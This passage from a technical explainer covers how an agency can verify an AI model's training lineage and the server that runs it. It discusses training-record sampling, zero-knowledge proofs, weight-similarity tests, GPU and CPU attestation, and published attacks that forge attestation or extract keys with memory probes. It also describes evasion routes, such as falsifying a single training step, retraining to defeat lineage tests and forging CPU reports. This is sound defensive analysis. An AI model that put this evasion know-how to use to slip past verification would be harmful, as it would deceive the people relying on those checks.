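In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. The tests covered only fine-tuning, on BERT, a small language model from 2018, and on a model that ranks search results, so they are thin evidence about training an eight-billion-weight base on hundreds of GPUs. The prototype used Intel's TEE for CPUs, and Spoczynski and colleagues say attestation for GPUs remains difficult. They also leave out physical attacks on the hardware, which is a serious omission here because the contractor or its cloud provider has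 the machines in its own building. Nobody can produce such a record for a model that already exists.

### Repeating part of the training

If the agency had the starting weights, data and code, it could in principle repeat the training and compare the final hash. This would be expensive, and GPU arithmetic often does not repeat exactly. In a common 16-bit number format, the values just above 2,048 are two apart, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Adding 1 twice therefore gives 2,048, while adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with the chip, software or timing. Small differences build up over many training steps, so two runs with the same inputs can end with different hashes.

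Engineers can force a fixed order, which usually slows the computation. A checker can also restart from a checkpoint, repeat a few steps and accept small differences, though any tolerance leaves some room for cheating.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) avoid much of this problem by repeating steps during the original run, on the trainer's own processors and with the same compiled program. Their system records every step in a chain of hashes, with each entry covering the data, the training algorithm's internal state, and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after the step. The system then repeats a random sample of steps, 1% in their tests. If the trainer swaps the weights between two steps, the fingerprint after the first step won't match the one before the second. A trainer who falsifies a step can keep the fingerprints consistent, but the system detects the falsification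 if it repeats that step.

If the system repeats each step with probability p, a trainer who falsifies k steps escapes detection with probability (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.01, a trainer who falsifies 100 steps escapes 37% of the time, and one who falsifies 500 escapes less than 1% of the time. The method works well against undeclared data spread over a long run. But a trainer who falsifies a single step has a 99% chance of escaping, and one step might be enough to copy in a foreign model's weights. The agency would want the system to always repeat any step that changed the weights by an unusually large amount.

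The method adds little overhead. For a model with two billion weights on two GPUs, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Its main weakness is that it relies on an obfuscated program on the trainer's machine to sign the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge, extract or alter that program, but a contractor that wanted to hide a foreign base model would have full control of the machine and a strong reason to attack the program. Their formal proof also uses a stronger cryptographic component, which they replaced for speed.

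### Mathematical proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a program or a chip. The contractor commits to the weights and data by publishing short fingerprints of them. It then expresses each training step as a large set of equations and produces a proof that it knows values satisfying all of them. The agency can check the proof in seconds without seeing the weights or the data. *zkDL* (2023) describes its proof as the first of this kind for deep-learning training.

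Producing the proofs is very slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one LoRA step takes 122 to 249 seconds on a data-centre GPU for models of 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. This is partly because many proof systems use whole numbers of about 256 bits, while GPUs are fastest at 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The proof must also cover every intermediate value in the calculation. Proving one step for a model with seven billion weights needs about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

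At those speeds, proving a 1,000-step fine-tune would take 34 to 69 hours on one GPU, which an agency might accept for an important model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes another system, which ties the proof to committed data and to rules about which data the trainer may use. Xia and colleagues list it at 17 to 31 seconds a step on two to four GPUs, for a model of unstated size.

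However, the agency's doubts are about the base model. A proof of the fine-tune would show that the contractor produced a41c from 77e0 in the declared way, but not how it obtained 77e0. If the base model took a month to train, proving that training on the same hardware at a thousandfold slowdown would take about 80 years. The contractor might also object to disclosing its methods. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs hide the data and the weights but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

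### Does one model descend from another?

If the agency holds the contractor's weights, it can check more directly by comparing them with the public weights of the foreign models it suspects. This requires no help from the contractor, but choosing a meaningful comparison is difficult.

In January 2026, a public dispute arose in South Korea over how a model had been made. Upstage had entered Solar Open 100B in a government contest to develop domestic models, and the head of another company, PsionicAI, alleged that it was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. He had found 96.8% similarity in parts of the LayerNorm parameters, a small group of numbers that rescale signals inside the network. Upstage's chief executive replied that these would look alike in any two models, which is plausible because developers usually set them all to one before training. Upstage made its full training record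 available at a public session on 2 January, and its accuser apologised the next day, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Newsspace reports that the science ministry required random starting weights and verified logs and checkpoints for a model to count as trained "from scratch".

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much better comparison. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and their order is arbitrary. If two developers train separately, unit 17 in one model need not resemble unit 17 in the other. Fine-tuning mostly leaves the units where they were. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the pairing follows the original order. For unrelated models every order is equally likely, so the test gives the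 exact probability that they would match this closely by chance.

Zhu and colleagues tried this test on the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the same architecture, and it identified all 69 related pairs. One model's developers had started from Llama 2 and trained it on 750 billion more tokens (word fragments), more than a third of the amount used in Llama 2's original training.

A supplier can defeat this version by shuffling the units, which leaves the model's output unchanged, so Zhu and colleagues built a second test. In many models each unit has two sets of incoming weights, and a shuffle has to move both together. The test matches the two models' units using each set separately, then checks whether the two matchings agree. It works despite shuffling and some changes of architecture, and it still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch. It doesn't give an exact probability,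 although its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models behaved much like exact probabilities.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) avoids the shuffling problem by multiplying together the weight matrices on either side of the hidden units. Reordering or rescaling the units doesn't change the product. The method then subtracts a pattern that all trained models of this kind share and compares what is left. Two close descendants of Llama 2 scored above 0.99 out of 1. Code Llama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Seven unrelated models with the same architecture all scored within 0.0004 of zero.

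The gap is large, but seven unrelated models are too few to support a strong formal claim. Under Thakur and Khoury's method, they only bound the chance of a false match at one in eight. The method also requires both models to have the same depth and width, and it doesn't show which of two related models came first. If the contractor's model matched a Chinese one, both might descend from Llama, so the agency would need to test against Llama too and check release dates.

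A supplier who expects a test can also train against it. On small networks, Thakur and Khoury pushed a descendant's score down to the threshold for unrelated models with only a 1.5% loss in performance. Pushing it reliably below the threshold led to a 12% loss. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues that fingerprints which reduce the weights to a few summary statistics fail in many lineage cases. Newer methods use other traces. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) uses biases left by the random starting weights and tests this method on descendants of Llama 2 with up to 500 billion tokens of further training. *FNF* (2026) is meant for copies whose makers changed the architecture but reused the weights. An agency would benefit from running several tests that work differently, since a supplier who had prepared for one might fail another.

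None of these tests can find an ancestor that the agency does not have. They also miss distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate another model's answers. Distilled models scored about 0.002 in Thakur and Khoury's tests, the same as unrelated models, because they copy the other model's behaviour but not its weights. If the contractor had distilled a foreign model, the evidence would be in the data used to train the new model, so the agency would need the records of that data.

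Lineage is harder to test if the contractor only lets the buyer query the model. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the fact that models retain the later part of their training data better than the earlier part. If the suspect model predicts a base model's later training examples better than its earlier ones, it probably descends from that base. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned models, and for all but six, the probability of such a strong pattern arising by chance was around one in 100 million or less. But the tester needs the order of the base model's training data, and a foreign developer has little reason to supply it.

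*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a test that uses only the models' answers. It checks whether the suspect model agrees with its supposed parent more often than control models do. The choice of controls matters a great deal because output alone can mislead. Zhu and colleagues found that Code Llama's output differed more from that of its parent, Llama 2, than the output of two unrelated models did. The agency should get the weights if it can.

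Even a clear result may not settle whether the contractor broke the rules. Another entrant in the Korean contest, Naver, had used a vision encoder, a separate network that turns images into input for the language model. The encoder's weights were 99.5% similar to those of Alibaba's Qwen series, according to Finejin's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components*. The government disqualified Naver, but SemiAnalysis reports that it did not decide that such components also had to be trained from scratch until after the companies had submitted their models. An agency that wants to exclude foreign weights should state in the tender whether the ban covers encoders, adapters and distilled models.

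## How does a server prove what it is running?

After an agency checks a model's signature and history, it has to load the model on a server. Anyone who controls that server's firmware or operating system could swap the model after the check, or copy the analyst's forty field reports out of memory. Hardware attestation gives the agency evidence about the server, based on a record the machine builds as it starts.

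### Measured boot

A server starts in stages. Permanent code in a chip starts a bootloader, the bootloader starts the operating system's kernel, and the kernel starts the serving software. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control and adds the hash to a register, a small piece of protected storage. Software can't write a value of its choice to the register. It can only "extend" it, which makes the hardware compute

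new = H(old ‖ measurement)

Here H is a hash function, "old" is the register's current value, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The register resets to zero only when the machine restarts.

The table shows a normal start and one in which an intruder has replaced the bootloader. The hashes are invented and shortened to four digits.

| Step | Normal start | Replaced bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Power on | 0000 | 0000 |
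| Permanent code measures the bootloader | H(0000 ‖ 51d0) = c408 | H(0000 ‖ e377) = 18bd |
| Bootloader measures the kernel | H(c408 ‖ 9ab3) = 7e15 | H(18bd ‖ 9ab3) = 40c9 |
| Kernel measures the serving software | H(7e15 ‖ 27fe) = f62a | H(40c9 ‖ 27fe) = d571 |

In this example, the intruder's bootloader loads an altered kernel but submits the genuine kernel's hash, 9ab3. But the register already held 18bd before that bootloader ran. To get back to the normal value, the bootloader would have to find some x for which H(18bd ‖ x) = 7e15. Nobody knows a faster way than guessing, which would take around 2^384 guesses with a 384-bit hash. Restarting the machine clears the register, but the permanent code then measures the false bootloader again.

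The register's final value depends on the order of the measurements because each result goes into the next calculation. If the last two measurements were swapped, the register would go from c408 to H(c408 ‖ 27fe) = 3b90 and then to H(3b90 ‖ 9ab3) = a6e4, even though the same three pieces had loaded. This lets a checker detect a different load order, which is useful because a program that starts before a security tool may be able to disable it.

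The final value f62a shows only whether everything matched. To find out what went wrong, the verifier needs a log of the separate measurements, which the machine sends with its report. The log needs no protection of its own because the verifier repeats the calculation from its entries, and a falsified entry gives a result that differs from the signed register.

The permanent code is the root of trust, so the verifier has to take the manufacturer's word for it.

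An agency using a cloud also needs measurements of its own virtual machine, which Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) provide. TDX runs a confidential virtual machine, which is one inside a TEE, and records a measurement of its initial firmware and four registers of the kind described above. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the Greek security company CENSUS, reports a test of this on Google Cloud. The company's engineers built their own Ubuntu image, worked out what the registers should contain, and matched one of them exactly. They also reproduced the firmware's measurement with a Google tool. A match shows which firmware started, but customers can't read its source code because Google does not publish it.

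### Who checks the report?

The usual vocabulary for attestation comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence. The verifier compares the evidence with its reference values and issues a signed result. The relying party uses that result to decide, for example, whether to hand over a key.

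One program can do both of the last two jobs, as the key server in the opening section does, but separating them is practical because evidence differs between chips and vendors. If a ministry runs one verifier that understands all the formats, its other systems only need to trust that verifier's signature. The server can collect the verifier's result and present it to the relying party, or the relying party can pass the server's evidence to the verifier. In either case, something has to depend on the result. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out that attestation has no effect on security if the verifier only logs results that nobody reads.

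The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, with each request. The nonce shows that the hardware signed the report recently, so an intruder can't replay an old one, but it does not show when the machine took the measurements. A server that has been running for 200 days returns 200-day-old boot measurements under a new signature. Signed timestamps could help, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no trusted clock.

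A nonce also does not show which machine is at the other end of the connection. An intruder's server could forward the nonce to an honest server and send back that server's report. To prevent this, the confidential virtual machine generates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key in the report. The checker then accepts only a connection that uses that key. Intel's report has a 64-byte field for such data, which CENSUS used for the nonce and a hash of the server's certificate.

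### Inside an NVIDIA H100

TDX protects data in the CPU and its memory, but most of a large model's computation runs on a GPU. NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, introduced the first commercial TEE for GPUs. NVIDIA has published only a general description of the design, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. The team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, added logging to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, intercepted calls from the closed parts, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

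During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into fuses on the chip. The key cannot change, and only the chip's security hardware can read it. When the GPU starts, it combines this key with measurements of its early firmware to compute another key pair, the attestation key, and signs a certificate for it with the identity key. The GPU then signs its reports with the attestation key. Different firmware produces a different attestation key, so a GPU with altered firmware cannot sign with the approved version's key.

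Five certificates link the attestation key to NVIDIA. ("Model" in the table means a model of GPU.)

| Certificate | What it identifies | Key that signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The key that signs this GPU's reports | The GPU's identity key | The GPU |
| Device identity | This particular GPU | NVIDIA's provisioner key | The GPU |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA's authority for certifying devices | The model key | The driver |
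| Model | The GPU's product line | NVIDIA's root key | The driver |
| Root | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's root key | The driver, but the verifier uses its own copy |

An intruder who controlled the driver could supply a false root certificate with a false chain beneath it. The verifier therefore discards the root certificate supplied by the driver and uses one it already holds.

The verifier next checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. This check matters because the certificates practically never expire. In a sample result that Intel (2026) publishes for its own attestation service, the GPU's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999. If somebody extracted a GPU's identity key, NVIDIA would have to revoke that GPU's certificate, and verifiers would have to check for the revocation.

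The GPU then returns its report, signed with the attestation key. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier fetches the reference files for those two versions, which NVIDIA signs and hosts. It checks the signatures on the files and compares the records with the permitted values. If any record doesn't match, the GPU fails the check. If they all match, the user can switch the GPU to a "ready" state, which it must be in before it runs any work.

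A match does not prove that the GPU is running current firmware. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), says the GPU already rejects firmware that NVIDIA has not signed. The comparison therefore mostly catches genuine firmware in the wrong version or configuration. The verifier picks its reference files by the version that the GPU itself reports. An IETF page on NVIDIA's service lists files for driver 535.104.05, while Intel's 2026 sample shows 590.48.01. If NVIDIA still considers the older file valid, a GPU with the older firmware would match it. An agency that wants current firmware has to set a minimum version in its own policy.

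The term "driver measurement" is also misleading. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user modified the kernel driver, loaded it, and found that the GPU still passed attestation. According to the reply, the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". CENSUS came to the same conclusion. This is a serious gap if the agency checks only the GPU's report, because the driver sets up the encryption between the CPU and the GPU. The agency has to verify the driver through the CPU's measurements.

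### The encrypted link

The GPU cannot read a confidential virtual machine's private memory, and the cables and sockets between them are open to anyone with access to the server. As the GPU starts, NVIDIA's driver and a control processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret using SPDM, a standard protocol. Gu and colleagues count 44 keys derived from this secret: 32 for the engines that copy bulk data, six for the control processor and six for a security processor. Different keys protect data going to the GPU and data coming back. CENSUS also found 44 keys in use, in a store with 112 slots, so this part of Gu and colleagues' reconstruction is probably right.

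The model's weights appear to reach the GPU in encrypted blocks, though Gu and colleagues partly inferred the process because CUDA, the NVIDIA software that moves the weights, is closed-source. Software in the virtual machine encrypts each block and puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can read. The GPU copies the ciphertext and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Both sides advance a counter with every block, so an intruder who resends an old block causes an error. The weights then sit unencrypted in the GPU's memory because the GPU has to calculate with them, so the design relies on memory inside the chip's package being difficult to probe.

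The GPU also blocks the rest of the server from its protected memory and nearly all of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested this on an H100 by reading all 4.2 million register positions. With confidential mode off, about 8% returned values. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 positions still returned values. They found no public documentation of what each of those registers does and asked NVIDIA why they need to stay readable. They also found that some control data crosses the link unencrypted, a weakness related to the attacks on attestation.

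### Several GPUs, and the Blackwell generation

The agency's 140-gigabyte model needs at least two H100 GPUs, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. The GPUs exchange intermediate results over NVLink, a fast connection that passes through switch chips. For Hopper, NVIDIA offers a mode that gives a whole server's eight GPUs and four switches to one confidential virtual machine, so the verifier has to check all twelve devices. This mode leaves the traffic between the GPUs unencrypted for speed. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, confirms that somebody with physical access could intercept that traffic.

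Blackwell, the next generation, can encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware. NVIDIA lists support for up to eight GPUs on its B200 and B300 systems. The software came later than the chips. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user first reports that NVLink is missing from an eight-GPU confidential machine, and later that it works with the 590 driver.

Blackwell can also, in principle, work without staging buffers. Under the TDISP and IDE standards, the CPU attests the GPU and then lets it access the confidential virtual machine's private memory, and hardware encrypts the link between them. The CPU, the GPU and any switch in between must all support this. In early 2026 this method was still mostly a plan. Gu and colleagues note that both generations still used staging buffers with driver 590, and that Linux gained initial support for the new method in February.

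VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among the 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a rack. A verifier would then have to treat the whole rack as one machine. The programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) lists a talk on NVIDIA's plans for rack-level attestation, and the talk describes attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches together as a challenge.

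### Joining the CPU and GPU reports

The agency needs both reports because the GPU's report doesn't cover the software that sends it work, and the CPU's report doesn't cover the GPU. But if the agency checks them separately, an intruder could pass both checks by combining a genuine CPU report from one server with a genuine GPU report from another.

Intel's attestation service accepts the CPU and GPU reports in one request, covering up to eight GPUs. It checks the CPU evidence, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, and returns one signed result with a section for each device and an overall pass or fail for the GPUs. Intel's service can instead check the GPU evidence with a locally deployed verifier, but this still requires reference files and revocation status from NVIDIA.

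This combined check did not work on Google Cloud when CENSUS tried it in April 2025, so the engineers linked the reports manually. The client first checked the CPU's report, including the hash of the server's certificate. It then opened an encrypted connection, confirmed that the server was using that certificate, and had the software inside the virtual machine attest the GPU. Because the CPU's measurements showed that this software was the approved version, the client could trust it to attest the GPU attached to that machine rather than one elsewhere.

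Employees of Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have proposed a common format for combined results in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), which is a draft and not a standard. An optional field records whether the verifier could prove that all the devices belong together, with the possible values "true", "false" and "unknown". An agency should presumably accept only "true". The draft also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink. That rules out the usual way to run a model too big for one GPU, so the draft in its present form would not cover the 140-gigabyte model on a set of H100s.

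### Releasing the key

Releasing a model's decryption key only after attestation is one of the standard uses that Birkholz and colleagues list. With a confidential virtual machine and one GPU, the exchange could run as follows:

1. The agency stores the encrypted weights on the server and keeps the decryption key on a key server elsewhere.
2. The confidential virtual machine starts, and the hardware measures its firmware and kernel.
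3. The virtual machine generates a temporary key pair and asks the key server for a nonce.
4. The CPU side produces a signed report with the measurements, the nonce and a hash of the temporary public key. The GPU produces its own report.
5. A verifier checks both reports and confirms that they belong together.
6. If both pass, the key server encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it. If either fails, it sends nothing.
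7. The virtual machine recovers the key, decrypts the weights, and copies them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

An administrator who intercepts the message in step 6 gets only ciphertext, because the private half of the temporary key never leaves the virtual machine. Kostal and colleagues use the same all-or-nothing rule and a similar temporary key. They also require the server to block any later hardware change, such as plugging in another GPU, because the result describes only the devices present when the verifier collected the evidence.

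A separate key server also lets the agency withdraw a machine's access by refusing the key the next time the machine starts. But if the key server is unreachable, the model cannot start. CENSUS describes an alternative in which the virtual machine creates its own storage key and seals it to its measurements, so that only the same machine in the same state can recover it. This works without a network connection, but nobody outside can revoke the key. Updates are also harder because a new kernel changes the measurements and locks the machine out unless somebody reseals the key first.

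Even a correctly released key can go to a machine that an administrator can access. Many operators manage their servers with Kubernetes, which has a command for opening a session inside a running workload. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that an administrator can use this command to act as the most privileged user inside a confidential virtual machine. The TEE keeps out the host's software, but it doesn't stop this session because the virtual machine's own software provides it.

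Their system also checks the application. A module in the virtual machine's kernel hashes the running machine-learning program and signs the result, and a separate service releases the keys only after the virtual machine, the GPU and the program have all passed. The system also disables the kernel's memory-dumping functions so that an administrator inside the machine cannot use them to save the program's memory to a file. An agency could instead remove the remote session feature from its image, and the measurements would show the removal.

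### Where does the model's hash come in?

This process does not measure the model unless the agency arranges it. The GPU measures its own firmware and configuration, and receives the weights later as ordinary data. The CPU side measures what starts the virtual machine. Intel's sample results for GPUs show the chip type, the driver and firmware versions, whether debugging is off, and the state of the certificates. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists similar entries, and neither source includes an entry for a model. A server could therefore pass every check while running a different model from the one the agency approved.

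Key release closes part of this gap. If the agency encrypts the weights with a method that detects changes, decryption will fail on any file that an intruder has altered or replaced. But the server could still load a different, unencrypted model, and its attestation report would look the same.

A stronger method is to put the weights on a read-only disk and use dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks the disk's contents against a tree of hashes. A single hash at the top of the tree covers every block, and the kernel checks each block as it reads it, so a changed weight causes a read error. The agency puts the top hash in the kernel's start-up settings, which the boot process measures, so changing that hash alters the register. However, every new model needs a new image and new reference values.

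Alternatively, a small program in the measured image can check the developer's signature, hash the model's signed manifest and extend a register with the result before loading the weights. The verifier can then compare that register with the hash of the manifest that the agency received from the developer. This method is easier to update, and it links the signature on the files to the machine's report. It works only if the verifier also checks the small program's measurement, since a malicious program could report one model and load another.

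The table shows where each component's hash would appear on a TDX server with an H100.

| Component | Where its hash appears | Who supplies the reference value |
|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware and configuration | GPU report | NVIDIA |
| Intel's TDX software | CPU report | Intel |
| Virtual machine's firmware | CPU report | The cloud provider |
| Kernel and start-up settings | CPU report | The agency, from its own image |
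| GPU kernel driver | CPU report, if the image or a measured disk contains it | The agency, from the driver it approved |
| Serving software | CPU report, if the agency measures it | The agency |
| Model weights | CPU report, if the agency measures them | The agency, from the developer's signed manifest |

### What the report leaves out

A report describes what the machine loaded, which may differ from what it is doing now. Suppose an attacker sends the serving software a malformed request that exploits a bug and takes control of the program in memory. The files on the disk haven't changed, so the measurements don't either, and the server passes its next check even with a fresh nonce. Restarting machines regularly would remove malicious code that exists only in memory, but it wouldn't fix the bug.

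The checks also depend on the chipmakers' honesty. NVIDIA issues the GPU's identity, decides which certificates to revoke, and publishes the values that count as correct. If it signed a malicious firmware version and published matching reference values, every verifier would accept it. Intel has similar power over the CPU's report. CENSUS found that Intel can derive the private key that certifies each processor's attestation key, and so could produce a valid signature on a false report, though CENSUS considers this unlikely. A government outside the United States may also worry that American law could one day compel either company to misuse this power.

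An agency learns little from comparing hashes of software it cannot examine. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a hash becomes meaningful only when it corresponds to something real, such as an audit of the code. An agency can arrange such an audit for its own image, but not easily for Intel's TDX software, because at the time of CENSUS's test Intel gave outsiders no way to rebuild that software and confirm its measurement.

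The GPU is even harder to check because most of its confidential-computing firmware is closed. Gu and colleagues could not determine which processor on the H100 prepares the attestation report. NVIDIA named one processor in a talk and another in its patents. Gu and colleagues conclude that this makes no difference to security, since both processors are inside the part of the chip that a user has to trust anyway. The uncertainty still shows how little an outside expert can confirm about that part.

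Research designs are not obviously better. In *SoK*, Wang, Huang and colleagues surveyed 51 designs for TEEs on GPUs and other accelerators, including the H100, and found that most lack features needed to make attestation reliable. Only 12 of the 51 had public source code. Most of the others are academic prototypes that no agency would buy. A government that wanted to replace NVIDIA's closed design with an open one would have few finished options. Meanwhile, a large customer could require an independent review of the GPU's firmware as a condition of purchase.

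## How has hardware attestation been defeated?

Attestation depends on a server protecting the data in its memory and the key that signs its reports. An attacker who reads the memory gets that machine's secrets, while one who gets the signing key can make any computer pass as a protected server and collect the model keys and documents an agency meant for a real one. Researchers did both in 2025 with cheap equipment and published further attacks in 2026.

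### Reading encrypted memory

The processor in a TEE encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips, so a probe on the wires between them picks up only ciphertext. On current Intel and AMD servers, however, this encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose an observer knows from a program's public code that it first writes "approve" to a certain address, and the probe records 9f3c. The program then overwrites it with "reject", and the probe records 41d0. If 9f3c appears at that address again, the observer knows, without decrypting anything, that the program has gone back to "approve".

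A program that signs data can reveal its private key in this way. In ECDSA, a common signature method, the software picks a fresh secret number k for each signature. It works through k a few bits at a time, and each group of bits selects an entry from a small table. The table's contents are not secret. An observer who has learned what each entry looks like when encrypted can see which one the software selects at every step, and so reconstruct k. The private key d then follows from

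d = (s·k − h) / r (mod n)

where r and s are the two halves of the signature, h is the hash of the message and n is a fixed public number. One signature is enough.

Three attacks in 2025 exploited deterministic encryption. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail worked on DDR5, which the latest servers use, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic, while Battering RAM also makes several addresses lead to the same physical place in memory, according to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026). An attacker can then reach protected memory through an address that should not lead there. AMD's processors check for such duplicates at startup, but Battering RAM creates them afterwards.

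### What TEE.fail achieved

Chuang, Seto and colleagues built the probe described in *TEE.fail* for under $1,000 from parts available second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system to steer the right data past the probe. This is a small obstacle in practice, because a TEE is supposed to protect data from whoever controls the operating system. The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs.

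On Intel servers, the team extracted the key that certifies each processor's attestation keys. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign any report. In one demonstration, a forged report containing nonsensical measurements passed Intel's check. Intel's service rated the attacked machines "UpToDate", its status for a fully trusted platform, so installing every patch would not have helped.

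Chuang and colleagues took signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD servers, but they do not report forging AMD's attestation. The processor had a new feature that hides ciphertext from the host's software, but not from a probe. Intel's design is more exposed to forgery because it keeps attestation keys in main memory, as Sakurai points out.

The attack also defeated NVIDIA's check without breaking the GPU. A GPU's report does not identify the virtual machine that requested it, so the verifier relies on the CPU's report to link the two. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the CPU's report, they presented a genuine GPU report from another computer as their own. They ran a chatbot interface and a programming notebook without TEE protection, and both passed NVIDIA's check. If an agency sent its analyst's forty field reports to such a machine, the machine's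 owner could read them all. A Blackwell GPU would probably not have prevented this, because the failure was in the CPU's report.

Forged attestations can therefore threaten an agency even if nobody has tampered with its servers. If the agency's key server accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can buy a server, extract its attestation key at home, and use that key to request the model with a forged attestation.

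### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD replied that they do not design their TEEs to resist such attacks. Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), named after the attack, maintains the company's earlier position on WireTap and Battering RAM, and names the 4th and 5th generations of Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

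No general fix has followed. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption by updating microcode, the low-level code inside a processor. An earlier version of Intel's TEE for personal computers varied the encryption on every write, but Intel gave this up when it expanded protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix. Programmers can protect individual secrets by storing a changing counter beside them, so that the same data no longer encrypts to the same ciphertext. A version quoted in a comment on Schneier's blog, discussed below, adds a 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data. This doubles the memory needed, so it is more practical for a few keys than for everything a server handles.

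Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) rejects the chipmakers' reply because physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". One of his readers answered that TEEs are mainly for stopping malicious software and checking what a machine has loaded, and that resisting physical attack needs special tamper-proof hardware. The chipmakers did publish this limit in advance, but the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) by ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, notes that cloud companies often market the technology as being as secure as a customer's own machines. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's design assumes an attacker may have physical access and intercept traffic between the CPU and GPU. However, the design depends on a CPU whose maker excludes memory probes from its threat model.

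How far the reply holds depends on where the server is.

The reply is reasonable for a guarded government facility, because the agency decides who enters the room. An air gap also prevents an outsider's server from contacting the key server with a forged report. ANSSI recommends dedicated hardware and physical protection for users who fear targeted attacks by a cloud provider. A TEE is still useful in such a facility against administrators who work remotely.

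Large commercial cloud providers have guards, biometric locks and cameras, so a stranger is unlikely to reach a server. An agency using one of these clouds still has to trust the provider, and a government with power over the provider might compel it to cooperate in secret. An agency may accept this risk if the cloud is in its own country, but a foreign government has more reason to worry.

The reply fails for **a server intercepted in transit**, because nobody may be guarding it. An attacker could start the server, extract its key with a probe, remove the probe and send the server on. The server would then pass every check, because its hardware and firmware would be genuine and unchanged, but the attacker would still have a working key. Sakurai suggests resetting the platform's identity on arrival. Intel's factory reset gives a machine a new identifier, so the agency can reject reports made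 under the old one.

**A malicious insider** could be a technician who replaces memory modules. This person has a good reason to open the server, and 15 minutes of work on it may not attract attention. The chipmakers' reply doesn't protect against this person. Requiring two people at an open server, installing cameras and keeping inventories of parts are more useful. ANSSI concludes that confidential computing adds significant protection but isn't secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks.

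### Leaks between the CPU and GPU

Someone who controls the host's software can also learn something from the traffic between the CPU and GPU. Gu and colleagues studied the H100 and identified six paths by which data moves between the GPU and a confidential virtual machine. They checked whether the host could read or change anything in the staging buffers.

| Path | What it carries | What the host can see or change |
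|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | The driver's instructions and the replies | It can read the headers but not the contents, and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Data the driver reads from or writes to GPU memory | The time taken may reveal the size of a transfer |
| Memory faults | Encrypted records of program errors | It can see when the GPU records a new fault |
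| Unified virtual memory | Instructions for managing memory that the CPU and GPU share | It can change some queue positions and progress signals, though signatures may still block altered instructions |
| Memory scrubbing | Instructions to erase freed memory | It can read the instructions and may be able to falsify the signal that erasure has finished |
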